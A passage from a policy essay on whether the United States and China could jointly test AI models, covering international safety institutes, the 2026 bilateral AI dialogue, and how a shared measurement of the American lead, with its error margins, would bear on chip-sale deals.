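Some governments already test AI models together. In November 2024, national AI institutes formed an international network whose ten founding members included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, but not China. For their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the largest Llama 3.1 model on general academic knowledge, answers in several languages, and whether it invented facts that weren't in a text it had been given. The institutes found that even slight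 differences in method could affect the results.

Later exercises added more languages and tested agents, which use software to carry out tasks. In 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are friendly institutes with no strong reason to deceive one another. If even they get different scores from the same open model, a disagreement between American and Chinese testers wouldn't by itself be evidence of cheating.

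China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 and brings together existing research institutions. It could run a common protocol with CAISI without either country joining the other's organizations. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 is a technical template, but in that test two allies examined a rival's model.

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has had an advisory panel with members nominated by about 30 governments, including China's. It reviews published research on what AI can do, the risks it creates and how to manage them. Rival states can therefore start from the same summary of the evidence. But the report doesn't test models itself, and it can't assess an internal model if nothing has been published about it.

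The United Nations created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals rather than as government representatives, and no more than two may come from the same country. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel's task is to summarize existing research. The American vote suggests that Washington would be reluctant to accept the panel's measurement of the American lead even if the panel had its own laboratory.

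### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue of 2026 in September, as part of their eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) contrasted the talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. The leaders' summit that followed produced no formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line before it began, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

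The two governments then described the same decisions differently. The American statement announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Both said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither passage mentioned tests. The names matter little, but for a common protocol the two sides would have to agree on terms that are much harder to define, such as a successful attack or a new model.

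The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute linked to China's Ministry of State Security, has called for the two countries to share terms for describing risks without sharing model parameters. Shared terms are a sensible place to start, since part of the Vienna dispute was about who counted as a soldier, but they would not reveal who is ahead. Keeping parameters private would rule out a tester that needed to see them. It would still allow a common protocol, and protected hardware if the Chinese government trusted it.

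An incident channel would create some of the same technical links. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He expected this to require dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing safety institutions. Such staff could also compare test methods. Chris McGuire, despite his doubts about cooperation, said dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

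Treasury Secretary Bessent went further with his plan to exchange testing practices, which could mean anything from a general presentation to a working harness and a list of token limits. Only the more detailed exchange would help much with measuring the gap. Either kind would become a shared assessment only if both sides then tested something and compared the results.

Trump and Xi reached an understanding on human control of military AI at their Shenzhen meeting on 18 and 19 November, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but according to WGCU's *Trump touts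 meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a common test or any result of the exchange that Bessent expected. The two governments were talking more about other subjects. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that defense officials had held two days of talks in Washington on crisis communications, and that another group had met in Shanghai to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. A memorandum on preventing military accidents was still unfinished. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they would have another chance to discuss AI.

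### When a shared assessment would ease the fear

A shared assessment would help a deal most if the leader overestimated what the rival would gain, as in the earlier example with Grieco's formula. If poor elicitation caused the error, a joint test of the rival's model could correct it, and the leader would then accept the deal. The test might show that the rival already had a better model than the one on offer.

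Joint measurement could also help if the leader cared mainly about staying ahead and turned out to have a long lead. A government that had feared it was only three months ahead, but learned it was ten months ahead, could sell chips that narrowed the lead by two months with little risk of losing first place. The rival's reaction matters too, since in some race models a very hostile laggard takes more risks when it knows it is far behind.

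The same test would confirm the leader's fear if the lead were short. If American officials who thought they were eight months ahead learned they were only three months ahead, they would probably refuse a chip sale that narrowed the lead by two months, and the better estimate would justify the refusal. China might also be slower to approve any deal that limited its progress, because it would see that it could soon catch up alone.

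A joint measurement that put the American lead at four to eight months, in line with most independent estimates, would be less alarming than Chinese claims of two or three months, but it might disappoint officials who think the United States leads "by a lot". Better elicitation of Chinese models would probably shorten the measured lead further. Including American internal models could reveal a much larger gap, but American companies might refuse to submit them. The joint figure could then understate the American lead, while the evidence that would reassure the United States stayed secret.

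Measurement error also limits what a joint assessment can detect. Epoch AI's score for Kimi K3 is uncertain by roughly two months of progress either way. An assessment with that much error could detect a transfer that narrowed the lead by six months, but not one that narrowed it by one month. If the error came only from having too few independent questions, reducing it to half a month would take about 16 times as many questions. More questions would not correct an error that affected all of them, such as one caused by a bad harness.

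Repeated tests would help more than a single comparison. If the two sides tested their models every six months and exchanged a safety method partway through, each could see whether the other's scores then rose faster than their earlier trend. A faster rise wouldn't prove that the exchange had caused it, but scores close to the earlier trend would weaken the fear that the exchange had helped the rival catch up. The governments would learn little if either side changed the tests or stopped submitting its best models.

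They could also agree to answer a few specific questions, such as whether a model can break into a company network without human help, instead of ranking models overall. Kimi K3 and several American models have each completed the same simulated attack at least once. A joint finding of that kind would give both governments a reason to exchange defensive methods, whoever was ahead. It would also reveal much less about the lead than a score on a common scale. The two countries would still have to decide which defensive methods they could share without helping the other side attack.
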